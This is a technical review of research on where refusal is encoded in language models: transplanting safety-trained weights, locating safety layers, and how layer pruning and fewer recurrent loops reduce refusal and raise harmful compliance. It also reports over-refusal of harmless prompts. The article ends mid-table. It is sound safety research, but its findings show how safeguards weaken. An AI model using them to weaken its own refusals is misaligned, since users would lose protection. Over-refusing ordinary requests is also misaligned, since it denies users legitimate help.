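Zong and colleagues tested whether part of a safety-trained model could make another model refuse. They used two pairs of models, each with the same architecture:

- RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 28 layers. The first model had safety training on about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 of them direct harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks.
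- saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers. The first model is a safety-tuned version of Llama's instruction-following variant.

The researchers replaced selected weights in the model without safety training and counted the explicit refusals in its answers by hand. They drew harmful prompts from three collections, keeping up to 30 per collection that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. A perfect transfer of refusal would therefore score close to 30. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30.

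| Weights copied | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | RealSafe: SGXSTest | RealSafe: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
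| Five middle layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest result is that the MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. In a larger test on the RealSafe pair, the MLP weights transferred 61 refusals on 100 harmful prompts, while the attention weights transferred 8. Part of this advantage may arise because the MLP parts hold more than 80% of each layer's weights in both families. The MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. In the larger test, the altered model refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that Zong and colleagues had selected to reveal this problem.

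The evidence on depth is less consistent. In the Llama pair, the first half of the network transferred much more refusal than the second half. In the RealSafe pair, the second half transferred at least as much as the first, and much more in the larger test (44 refusals against 24). Copying five middle layers transferred some refusal in the RealSafe pair and none in the Llama pair.

A difference between the pairs could explain some of this. The safety-trained Llama model was trained from the instruction-following variant, but it is paired with the plain pre-trained model. The copied weights therefore include general chat training as well as safety training, and a few layers of a chat model may be of little use in a model that was never trained to act as an assistant. Zong and colleagues suggest instead that the amount and variety of safety training might matter, but leave the question open.

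### How strong is the case for layers 8 to 11?

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. They also ran a greedy search, which starts with the block that produces the most refusals and repeatedly adds whichever block increases refusals most. The search selected layers 8 to 11 first for both pairs on all three collections. They describe this as a consistent concentration of refusal in the middle of the network.

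The margins were tiny, however. In four searches, layers 8 to 11 beat the next-best block by one refusal: 7 to 6, 10 to 9, 2 to 1, and 1 to 0. The other two searches, both on SGXSTest, were ties. Five of the seven RealSafe blocks produced three refusals each, and none of the eight Llama blocks produced any. Zong and colleagues broke ties by choosing the block with more answers that were safe without being explicit refusals.

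A margin of one is well within the noise, because the models generated text with some randomness and the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. The paper's tests of the full RealSafe transplant happen to show how much this matters. The transplant was tested under three different orders of adding the blocks, which all produce the same model once every block is in place, yet it refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless prompts.

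The agreement between the six searches is more persuasive than any single margin. If each search picked its first block at random, all six would agree about once in 25,000 attempts. The searches are not independent, because three of them share each pair of models, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. In the larger RealSafe test, layers 8 to 11 again came first with 13 refusals out of 100, followed by layers 20 to 23 with 11 and layers 4 to 7 with 8. The other blocks had between 4 and 7. This suggests that the whole network contributes to refusal, with a slight peak at layers 8 to 11.

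The blocks also interact strongly. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time produced three TwinPrompt refusals in total, while copying them all together produced 21. In the RealSafe pair, copying the seven blocks separately produced 25 refusals in total, but copying them all together produced only 19. Refusals in that pair had reached 24 with six blocks, and adding the last block, layers 0 to 3, reduced them to 19. Five of the six searches included at least one drop like this.

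These interactions make it hard to attribute a fixed share of the effect to any block. Layers 8 to 11 were the best single choice in the Llama pair, but on their own they restored at most 2 refusals out of 30. *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized*, a forum post on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reaches a similar view. Its experiment disabled refusal at one layer at a time. One "master" layer stood out, but the post concludes that refusal is not located only in that layer.

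### Why early and middle layers can both be right

To refuse a request, a model must work out what the request is about and whether it is harmful, turn that judgement into a tendency to refuse, and produce the words of a refusal. These steps need not happen in the same layers, and one can change without the others. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identified a direction in the running vector that represents harmfulness and is distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing the vector along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful.

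According to the same study's project page, the harmfulness signal appears at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal appears at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it. Li and colleagues measured at the last position of the prompt, so their gap may reflect the forming refusal more than the recognition of harm, although they describe the safety layers as the part that recognises malicious requests. *HARC* (2026) also treats the harmfulness and refusal directions as separable, and reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its answer.

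The three methods of finding refusal also ask different questions. Deletion tests whether a layer is necessary. Amplification tests how sensitive refusal is to a layer. Copying tests whether a layer's weights are sufficient to make another model refuse, and it can only detect differences between the two models. An invented model with three relevant layers shows how they can disagree:

| Layer and its job | Delete the layer | Amplify the layer | Copy it into the model without safety training |
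|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 works out that the request is about a bomb | Refusal fails, and so does much else | Unpredictable, since many abilities depend on it | No effect, because the other model already has this ability |
| Layer 10 turns this into a tendency to refuse | Refusal fails | More over-refusal | Some refusal, if later layers can express it |
| Layer 28 turns the tendency into "I'm sorry" | Refusal becomes weaker or garbled | Little effect unless the tendency is already there | No effect, because there is no tendency to express |

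In this model, deletion would identify layers 3 and 10, the other two methods would identify mainly layer 10, and all three would be correct. The early layers that Zhao and colleagues found could supply the understanding that refusal depends on, while safety training mostly changes the layers after them. The published experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, partly because no group applied all three methods to the same model and prompts.

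A signal can be readable at a point where the model does not use it. In a recurrent-depth model, which applies the same layers several times, harmfulness is already readable after one pass, but this does not mean that the model could refuse at that point.

### What this predicts about pruning later layers

The usual selection scores tend to choose layers in the second half of the network, short of the very end. Removing layers 21 to 28 of a 32-layer model, for example, would cut a quarter of its layers but keep every layer in the ranges that Li and colleagues found. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts forms in those ranges and then levels off, so their results predict that the pruned model would still separate the two kinds of prompt. It might not refuse the harmful ones, though, because the angle between two vectors does not show which words the remaining layers will produce.

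Smaller models have fewer layers above the safety layers that could be removed. Gemma-2B has only 18 layers, and its safety layers extend to layer 11. Removing a quarter of the network would take four or five of the six or seven layers above that, and removing more layers would probably reach the safety layers.

The copying experiments give more reason to worry about removing late layers. In the Llama pair, the search added the MLP weights of layers 20 to 23 last on two collections, raising refusals from 12 of 30 prompts to 21 on TwinPrompt and from 12 to 17 on AdvBench. Pruning often removes layers like these, and a search that tested blocks one at a time would have rated them worthless. On SGXSTest, though, adding the same block reduced refusals from 8 to 4. Unlike a deleted block, a block without safety training still performs its ordinary computation, so these numbers can't be used to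 estimate the effect of pruning.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also points to the later layers. It traced signals associated with harmful and harmless prompts through a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model in eight languages. The early layers showed no such signals. Both signals peaked in late layers in every language for Qwen and Gemma, and in five of the eight for Llama. Llama's few middle-layer peaks were at layers 14, 18 and 19, all deeper than the range Li and colleagues give for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (6 to 12). Only layer 14 falls within their range for Llama-2-7B-Chat (6 to 14). If the late layers compute these signals, removing those layers could seriously weaken refusal. But a signal can also peak in late layers because earlier layers have been building it up, in which case a pruned model might keep a weaker version.

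Pruning the late layers could disrupt refusals by changing the opening of the reply, where safety training has had most of its effect. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its pre-trained version on harmful prompts and found that the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens of the reply. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers mostly affect the immediate next token. However, the output head acts directly on the running vector, so the refusal could survive with little contribution from the late layers if the middle layers have already pushed the vector far enough towards "I'm sorry".

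A pruned model might therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a similar effect from hostile fine-tuning, which can reverse a model's refusals while barely changing its internal representation of harm. Researchers could test a pruned model by adding the refusal direction to its running vector, as Arditi and colleagues did with intact models. If the pruned model then refuses, its remaining layers can still express a refusal, and the fault lies in the signal that reaches them. If it produces neither a refusal nor a sensible answer, the pruning has probably damaged its ability to write coherent replies.

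## Pruning and retraining four small instruction-tuned models

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned and retrained four chat models, and measured refusal and five other abilities after each step. All four models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, a size developers increasingly use for agents on phones and laptops. These agents have to call software tools and return well-formed data, as well as refuse dangerous requests.

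### The cuts and the tests

Dhoka and colleagues ranked the layers by Block Influence and deleted those with the lowest scores, though never the first layer.

| Model | Layers | Deleted layers (counting from 0) | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 12, 13 | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 13 to 16, 24 to 26 | 25% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 24 | 6, 20 to 22 | 16.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 8, 13 | 12.5% |

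The scores come from 126 examples in the healing data, 21 of each of six kinds. One kind mixes harmful and ordinary requests, so these scores probably reflect at least a few harmful prompts, unlike scores computed on books or web text.

The share of deleted layers differs between models because the researchers wanted each ability to be damaged but still measurable. When they removed four of Llama's 16 layers, five of the six abilities fell to chance. The results can therefore be used to compare abilities within a model, but a larger drop in Qwen than in OLMo may only mean that Qwen lost more layers.

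The six abilities were:

- structured output: writing data in the JSON format according to a given template
- function calling: naming the right software tool and giving it the right arguments
- instruction following: obeying instructions that a program can check
- maths: 200 problems from GSM8K
- knowledge: 300 MMLU questions, scored by the probabilities of the answer letters
- safety: 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest

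*XSTest* (2023) is a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 contrasting prompts that a model should refuse. A high refusal rate on the safe prompts therefore does not mean that a model refuses ordinary questions as often. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. Their balanced safety score averages the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the answer rate on harmless ones.

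### Function calling and maths broke first

Every model lost almost all of its function-calling and maths ability. The table shows retention, and also gives chance-corrected figures for knowledge and safety, where models can score points by guessing.

| Model | Function calling | Maths | Knowledge, raw | Knowledge, corrected | Safety, raw | Safety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
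| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Each model kept much more of its safety than of its maths ability, even after the correction. The comparison with knowledge is less clear. Safety held up better than knowledge in three models, but two of them, Llama and OLMo, scored only 7 and 11 points above guessing on MMLU before pruning, so they had little measurable knowledge to lose. The other two models gave opposite results. Qwen kept more of its safety than of its knowledge, while SmolLM2 kept 68% of its knowledge and 29% of its safety.

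The pruned models kept 4% to 49% of their original scores on structured output and 20% to 66% on instruction following. In three models, retention for instruction following was within 4 percentage points of corrected retention for safety: 43% and 39% in Llama, 33% and 29% in SmolLM2, and 66% and 64% in OLMo. This is consistent with the pruned models refusing less mainly because they had become worse at responding to requests in general. Qwen fits this explanation less well, since it kept 20% of its instruction following and 37% of its safety.

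Differences in scoring probably exaggerate the contrast between refusal and function calling. A function call earns a point only if the tool's name and the arguments are correct, whereas a reply counts as a refusal if it contains one stock phrase near the start. After pruning, Llama wrote a machine-readable call on only 6% of the function-calling prompts, and Qwen on none. A model could still be able to choose the right tool but score zero because it can no longer produce the format. The maths result is harder to explain this way, because Shrestha and colleagues found that pruning also harmed arithmetic with single-digit answers.

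### How far the models agree

Dhoka and colleagues ranked the six abilities within each model from most to least damaged, and measured the agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. For $m$ rankings of $n$ items without ties,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $S$ measures how much the items differ in their total ranks. To calculate it, one adds up each item's ranks, subtracts the average total, squares the differences and sums them.

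With raw retention, $W$ is 0.92, so the models agree almost perfectly. With corrected retention it falls to 0.62. The average ranks, where 1 means the most damaged, are then:

| Ability | Average corrected rank |
|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.62 |
| Maths | 2.12 |
| Structured output | 3.25 |
| Knowledge | 3.75 |
| Safety | 5.00 |
| Instruction following | 5.25 |

Multiplying these by four gives rank totals of about 6.5, 8.5, 13, 15, 20 and 21, with an average of 14. The squared differences from that average add up to 173.5, and $12 \times 173.5 / (16 \times 210)$ is 0.62.

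Most of the drop in agreement comes from knowledge. In Llama, correcting for guessing moves knowledge from the least damaged ability to the most damaged. Safety's rank hardly changes, from fifth or sixth in every model before the correction to between fourth and sixth after it. Its place near the end of the order is therefore fairly secure, but its exact position relative to instruction following is uncertain.

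### Refusal still fell sharply

Before pruning, the four models refused between 66% and 97% of the harmful prompts. Afterwards they refused between 29% and 51%, even though safety was among the last abilities to break.

The ranking of losses would help a developer decide which abilities to check first after pruning. The refusal rate is more useful for deciding whether to release the pruned model, because it affects users regardless of how the model's maths ability changed. A model that can no longer solve word problems or call a tool can still write a threatening message or a simple scam email.

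The refusal gap, calculated here from the safety scores, supports a position between these two views. Pruning reduced the gap from 66 points to about 25 in Llama, from 46 to 17 in Qwen, from 48 to 14 in SmolLM2, and from 70 to 45 in OLMo. All four models still refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, though the difference was small in SmolLM2.

In Qwen, pruning also reduced over-refusal. The intact model refused 51% of the harmless prompts. The pruned model refused between 29% and 51% of the harmful prompts, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 17 points lower, so it must have refused roughly 12% to 34% of those. Refusals of harmful prompts also fell, and more steeply.

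Dhoka and colleagues also tried lighter cuts. Removing four of Qwen's layers reduced function calling to zero and maths to 1% of its original score. After losing one layer, Llama kept 35% of its maths and at least 75% of every other ability. The 75% is a raw figure, so it doesn't show that safety was largely preserved. Llama's raw safety retention was also 75% after the larger cut, even though it had lost about 60% of its refusal gap.

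### Healing copies the intact model's refusals

To heal the models, Dhoka and colleagues used the same basic method as Shrestha and colleagues, training each pruned model on answers written by its own intact version. They prepared six datasets, one of general instructions and one for each ability except knowledge. For the safety data, the intact model answered a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. They kept only valid or correct answers for the other four abilities, but they describe no such filter for safety. If the intact model refused any harmless requests, the pruned model could therefore have been trained to imitate those refusals.

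Most of the healing runs used 1 million tokens and LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. With equal shares of the six kinds of data, safety scores returned to between 96% and 104% of their original level. The models recovered roughly 87% to 112% of the refusal gap. Maths recovered only to between 15% and 38%. Healing for about 4.5 times as long raised maths to between 29% and 58%, while safety stayed near its original level. In these small models, refusal was much easier to restore than maths, provided the training data included refusals.

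However, the balanced score can hide large changes in behaviour, as it does for Qwen and SmolLM2. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from the reported safety scores and over-refusal rates.

| Model and healing data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, intact | 97% | 51% | 46 points |
| Qwen, equal shares | about 99% | 59% | about 40 points |
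| Qwen, shares in proportion to damage | about 68% | 9% | about 59 points |
| Qwen, no safety data | 50% | 6% | 44 points |
| SmolLM2, equal shares | 75% | 21% | 54 points |
| SmolLM2, automatically chosen shares | 43% | 8% | 35 points |

Intact Qwen refused half of the harmless prompts, and the model healed with equal shares learned to do the same. Even after longer healing, on 4.48 million tokens, it still refused 52% of them. This is to be expected when the intact model writes the training answers, because the healed model learns to copy its behaviour, including its faults.

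Without safety data, Qwen refused only 6% of the harmless prompts but also only 50% of the harmful ones. Its refusal gap was nearly the same as the intact model's, so the two have almost identical balanced scores. They behave very differently in practice, because the intact model refuses many more prompts of both kinds, including many reasonable questions.

The run without safety data gives a rough idea of how general retraining affects refusal. Qwen's gap rose from 17 to 44 points, so the healed model was much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. But it refused 50% of harmful prompts, and the pruned model may already have refused as many as 51%. At least part of the improvement came from answering harmless prompts that the pruned model had refused. General retraining seems to have restored much of the model's ability to distinguish the requests without restoring its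 original caution.

Training on harmless data may also have kept the refusal rate low, a risk that Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out for intact models fine-tuned with LoRA. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* attributes this risk to safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Healing a pruned model on data without refusals could therefore repair its general understanding while teaching it to begin every reply with an answer. The Qwen experiment can't separate these effects.

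For SmolLM2, the comparison is between equal shares of data and a mixture that a planning program chose to maximise predicted recovery across all six abilities. The program's mixture lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 8% and refusals of harmful prompts from 75% to 43%. The refusal gap therefore shrank from 54 points to 35, below the intact model's 48. This mixture made the model less cautious overall and also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

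A small amount of safety data may be enough to restore much of the lost refusal. In another set of runs, Dhoka and colleagues set each kind of data's share in proportion to how much pruning had damaged the corresponding ability. Safety looked only lightly damaged in raw retention, so its share would have been about 5 or 6% if the damage was the same on the planning and test prompts. With these mixtures, all four models refused roughly 68% to 79% of the harmful prompts. Qwen benefited most. It recovered much of its refusal without most of its over-refusal, and its gap was larger than the intact model's. In the other models, over-refusal differed from the equal-share runs by at most 4 points, so there is little reason to expect such a large benefit elsewhere.

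### What the refusal figures can't distinguish

Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers to harmful prompts were harmful, and they did not remove broken text before counting refusals. The drop in the refusal rate to between 29% and 51% therefore does not show that harmful compliance rose by the same amount.

Broken text could even account for the whole loss. Suppose that pruning leaves a model's decisions about refusal untouched but turns a fraction of its replies into gibberish that contains no refusal phrase. If a share $q$ of the replies to both kinds of prompt remains readable, then

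$$\text{gap after pruning} = q \times \text{gap before pruning}$$

and corrected safety retention is simply $q$. For Qwen, $q$ would be 0.37. The model would refuse about 36% of the harmful prompts and 19% of the harmless ones, and both figures fit within the ranges that the published results allow. The data can't tell this imaginary model, which never changes its mind about a readable reply, from one that has lost much of its tendency to refuse.

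Some independent evidence supports the first explanation. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) removed up to ten layers from the same Qwen model and discarded broken replies. At least 96% of the remaining replies to harmful prompts were refusals.

Phrase matching can also miss readable refusals. An early version of Dhoka and colleagues' classifier overlooked refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses, so they corrected it and rescored every reply. One of the researchers then labelled 240 replies from intact, pruned and healed models without knowing which model had produced each one. The classifier agreed with these labels 92% of the time. 94% of the replies it marked as refusals were refusals, and it detected 88% of all refusals. If these error rates apply equally to all the models,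 a measured refusal rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 43%, which would not change the overall findings.

Other researchers disagree about whether phrase matching is good enough for XSTest. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends it, citing an experiment in which three human annotators mostly agreed with the automatic labels, but notes that the method depends on stock wording, which models without instruction training do not reliably produce. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) found that a phrase list missed some of the ways its models refused, and used GPT-4 to classify the replies instead. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used GPT-4o, instructing it to count as refusals any polite explanations that redirect the user. Phrase matching could be harder to use on pruned models, because pruning may change their wording as well as whether they refuse. The 240 labelled replies included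 some from pruned models, but Dhoka and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

The safety test is also small. With 100 prompts of each kind, a pruned model's refusal gap has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. SmolLM2's gap after pruning was 14 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 26 points. Dividing by the original gap of 48 points gives a corrected retention between about 0.04 and 0.54, before allowing for uncertainty in the original gap. Safety came out well ahead of maths in all four models, so that contrast is more secure than any single safety figure.

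Dhoka and colleagues made one main cut per model and used only one method of choosing layers, though that choice can matter a great deal. The ranking also depends on the size of the cut. They chose cuts that left some abilities measurable, and a deeper cut would have lowered nearly all the scores so far that most of the ranking disappeared. Larger models may lose abilities in a different order.

### Did pruning hit the safety layers?

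If refusal depends on particular layers, the models that lost those layers should show the largest drop in refusal. Nobody has located the safety layers in these four models, but *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports ranges for other models. These allow a rough comparison by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

| Pruned model | Relative depth of deleted layers | Published ranges they overlap | Corrected safety retention |
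|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75% and 81% | None | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46–57% and 86–93% | Gemma-2B, and the edge of Phi-3-mini | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 25% and 83–92% | Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 50% and 81% | Gemma-2B | 0.64 |

SmolLM2 fits the prediction. Its deleted layer, layer 6, is well inside the range for both of the larger Llama models, and SmolLM2 kept less of its refusal gap than any other model. Layer 6 is also the closest deleted layer to the early layers that Zhao and colleagues identified, though it is slightly deeper.

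Llama-3.2-1B does not fit this pattern. If its safety layers are at the same relative depth as those in Llama-3-8B, they are layers 3 to 6. Pruning removed layers 12 and 13, yet the model lost about 60% of its refusal gap. Sparing the safety layers was evidently not enough to protect refusal as measured by the phrase classifier. This is consistent with the safety-layer account, which divides a model into three stages: an initial reading of the sentence, the detection of malicious intent, and a deeper analysis of the sentence's meaning. The deleted layers would belong to the last stage, so the pruned model might have recognised the harmful requests but failed to produce a coherent refusal.

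OLMo and Llama both have 16 layers, and both lost layer 13 and one other, which was layer 8 in OLMo and layer 12 in Llama. OLMo's cut came closer to the published safety ranges, yet OLMo kept more of its refusal gap (64% against Llama's 39%), structured output (49% against 6%) and instruction following (66% against 43%). In this pair, general damage predicts the loss of refusal better than the position of the cut does, although the models also differ in their training.

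The position of the refusal direction gives a similar result. *COSMIC* (2025) reports that the best layers for extracting this direction were 10 to 14 in Llama-3.1-8B (about 31–44% of depth) and 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B (54–68%). The difference between the families seems to hold in a much smaller Qwen model too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used layer 13 of 24 in Qwen1.5-0.5B (54%) and layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (34%). If Qwen2.5-1.5B resembles the 7B model, which also has 28 layers, pruning removed two of the layers where the direction is strongest (15 and 16). In Llama-3.2-1B, pruning removed none of the corresponding layers. Qwen also lost twice as large a share of its layers, yet the two models kept almost the same share of their refusal gap (0.37 and 0.39).

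Relative depth is a crude guide for such small models. One layer is about 6% of a 16-layer network and may do as much as two layers in a 32-layer one. The published safety ranges also differ so much that together they cover 19% to 61% of depth, so removing a layer near the middle is likely to overlap with at least one of them. The four models also differ in family, training and number of deleted layers, so differences in their refusal can't be attributed to position alone. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would need to compare at least two cuts in the same model, one inside that model's safety range and one outside, that do similar damage to its other abilities.

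## Fewer loops in recurrent-depth models and fewer layers in ordinary ones

When a pruned model stops refusing, either the missing weights or the reduced computation could be the cause. Recurrent-depth models help separate the two because they apply the same layers several times, so the number of passes can be cut without deleting any weights. Azizi and colleagues ran five such models at reduced depth, then removed layers from two ordinary models and measured refusal the same way. The recurrent-depth models tended to lose refusal faster than the ability to do grade-school maths. The ordinary models appeared to lose maths first, although that result depends a good deal on how broken text is treated.

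### How a recurrent-depth model works

A recurrent-depth model feeds the output of a block of layers, $f$, back into the same block:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x), \qquad k = 0, \dots, r-1$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_k$ is the model's internal state after $k$ loops, and $r$ is the total number of loops. The output head reads the final state $h_r$. Every loop uses the same weights, so whoever runs the model can choose $r$.

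Four of the five models belong to the Ouro family, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The smaller size has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both run all their layers four times, so the smaller model does as much computation as 96 layers while storing weights for only 24. Each size comes in a base version and a "Thinking" version with extra training in written reasoning.

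During pre-training, the Ouro models had to predict the next token after every loop, not just the last one. For a single prediction, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t \mid x)\,\ell^{(t)}(x) - \beta H(p)$$

where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction error after loop $t$, and $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that a small "exit gate" assigns to stopping there. The entropy term $H(p)$ keeps the gate from putting all its weight on the last loop. The output head therefore learns to read the state after each loop, which an ordinary model's output head never has to do for its intermediate layers.

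The fifth model, Huginn, comes from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). It has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats only its middle section, an average of 32 times during training.

Running fewer loops saves money. Each extra loop requires another full pass through the block, and in standard implementations the memory needed for attention also grows with the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Recurrent depth may also be spreading beyond small research models. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that OpenAI used it in a flagship model, though the concern there was hidden reasoning, not lost refusals.

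Zhu and colleagues measured safety at different loop counts before Azizi and colleagues, who write that no earlier work had done so. Zhu's team gave the Ouro models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers. The answers became safer as the number of loops rose from one to eight, even though the models had trained with four, and the team presented this as an advantage of extra loops. The later experiments examine how safety changes with fewer loops, and add harmless prompts, a maths test and a check for broken text.

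### Prompts, filter and measurements

Of the 260 harmful prompts, 100 came from JailbreakBench, 100 from AdvBench and 60 from the unsafe part of XSTest. Of the 200 harmless prompts, 100 came from JailbreakBench, matched by topic to its harmful prompts, and 100 from the safe part of XSTest. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a model trained to judge safety, labelled each answer as harmful or not and as a refusal or not, with help from a search for phrases that commonly open refusals. The researchers measured ability with 120 GSM8K maths problems.

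A safety judge can misclassify broken text. When Azizi and colleagues asked Ouro-1.4B-Thinking how to evade plagiarism software and allowed it only one loop, it produced rambling text about "bypassing bypasses" and then repeated ".com" more than 180 times. The judge scored this as harmful compliance. The researchers therefore discarded any answer in which more than 25% of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. They chose these thresholds using full-depth answers, and the filter kept 92% to 100% of those.

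The filter catches repetition but not other kinds of nonsense, so "coherent" in these results means only "not repetitive". The ordinary model Qwen3-1.7B, run with only 7 of its 28 layers, answered a question about insider trading with a long string of meaningless syllables. The string passed the filter because it contained little repetition, and the judge labelled it a refusal. At that depth, 82% of the answers to harmful prompts passed the filter.

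Azizi and colleagues measured refusal in four ways:

- The model answers freely, up to 512 tokens.
- The model has a limited budget for reasoning and must then answer, so that a long train of thought can't use up all the space.
- The researchers shorten each prompt's answers to the same length at every depth.
- The model writes nothing, and the researchers compare the probability it gives to a sentence that starts to comply with the probability it gives to a refusal.

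### What the Ouro models lose

The table shows the results for free answers. All columns except GSM8K count only answers that passed the filter.

| Model | Loops | Answers kept | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 92% | 89% | 15% | 74 points | 7.9% | 78% |
| | 2 | 88% | 72% | 15% | 57 points | 23.6% | 70% |
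| | 1 | 59% | 66% | 40% | 26 points | 27.0% | 43% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 100% | 87% | 5% | 83 points | 3.8% | 78% |
| | 2 | 99% | 71% | 6% | 64 points | 20.5% | 69% |
| | 1 | 38% | 31% | 17% | 13 points | 62.2% | 31% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 100% | 89% | 5% | 83 points | 3.5% | 80% |
| | 2 | 100% | 86% | 6% | 80 points | 5.4% | 78% |
| | 1 | 96% | 60% | 13% | 46 points | 34.4% | 52% |

The most practical result is for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at two loops. The model keeps 89% of its maths accuracy with half the compute, and almost all its answers are readable. But it helps with 53 of about 260 harmful prompts, up from 10, and an operator who tested only maths might well accept the two-loop setting without noticing this.

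Safety declined more than maths ability whether one counts failures or successes, but the gap is much smaller when one counts successes. Saying that harmful compliance became more than five times as common while maths accuracy fell by about a tenth compares a failure rate with a success rate. If one counts failures for both, maths errors became 1.4 times as common. If one counts successes for both, the share of harmful prompts that received no harmful help fell from 96% to 80%, or to 83% of its original level, while maths accuracy fell to 89% of its original level.

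The larger Thinking model barely changed at two loops. At one loop, its harmful compliance was almost ten times the full-depth rate. The filter kept 96% of the answers, so this comparison is fairly clean. For Ouro-2.6B, the base version, the filtered results cover only equal-length answers and at most three loops. Its refusal gap fell from 69 points at three loops to 30 at one, and harmful compliance rose from 12% to 36%. With a limited reasoning budget, its unfiltered gap fell from 69 points at four loops to 25 at one.

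Some of this help was probably of little use. At one loop, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking answered the question about insider trading by saying that it is illegal, then listed three steps that amount to finding someone with inside information, learning it and trading on it. The researchers chose to print examples with little potential for harm, so these may not be typical. However, a larger judge from the same family rated only 20% of this model's one-loop answers as harmful help, compared with 34% for the main judge. With both judges, harmful compliance rose clearly from four loops to one in all three models.

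### Is refusal really lost first?

Azizi and colleagues compared refusal with maths at one loop by subtracting the retention of GSM8K accuracy from the retention of the refusal gap. A negative number means that the model retained less of its refusal gap than of its GSM8K accuracy.

| Model | Refusal gap kept | GSM8K kept | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 16% | 40% | −24 points | −43 to −5 |
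| Ouro-1.4B | 36% | 55% | −19 points | −41 to +2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 56% | 65% | −9 points | −25 to +7 |

All three differences have the same sign, but only the first is statistically distinguishable from zero. That result comes from the model that produced the most broken text, and only 98 harmful and 75 harmless answers from it passed the filter. Without the filter, the differences are larger and two of the three are statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that refusal falls sharply is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it falls faster than maths performance.

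GSM8K is also fairly easy for these models. Zhu and colleagues report results at each loop count on harder tests, including OlympiadBench (olympiad-level science problems) and AIME 2025 (a maths competition for strong American school students). They sampled the models' answers and used a different judge to score them, so the comparison below is rough.

| Share of full-depth result kept | 1.4B-Thinking, two loops | 1.4B-Thinking, one loop | 2.6B-Thinking, two loops | 2.6B-Thinking, one loop |
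|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89% | 40% | 98% | 65% |
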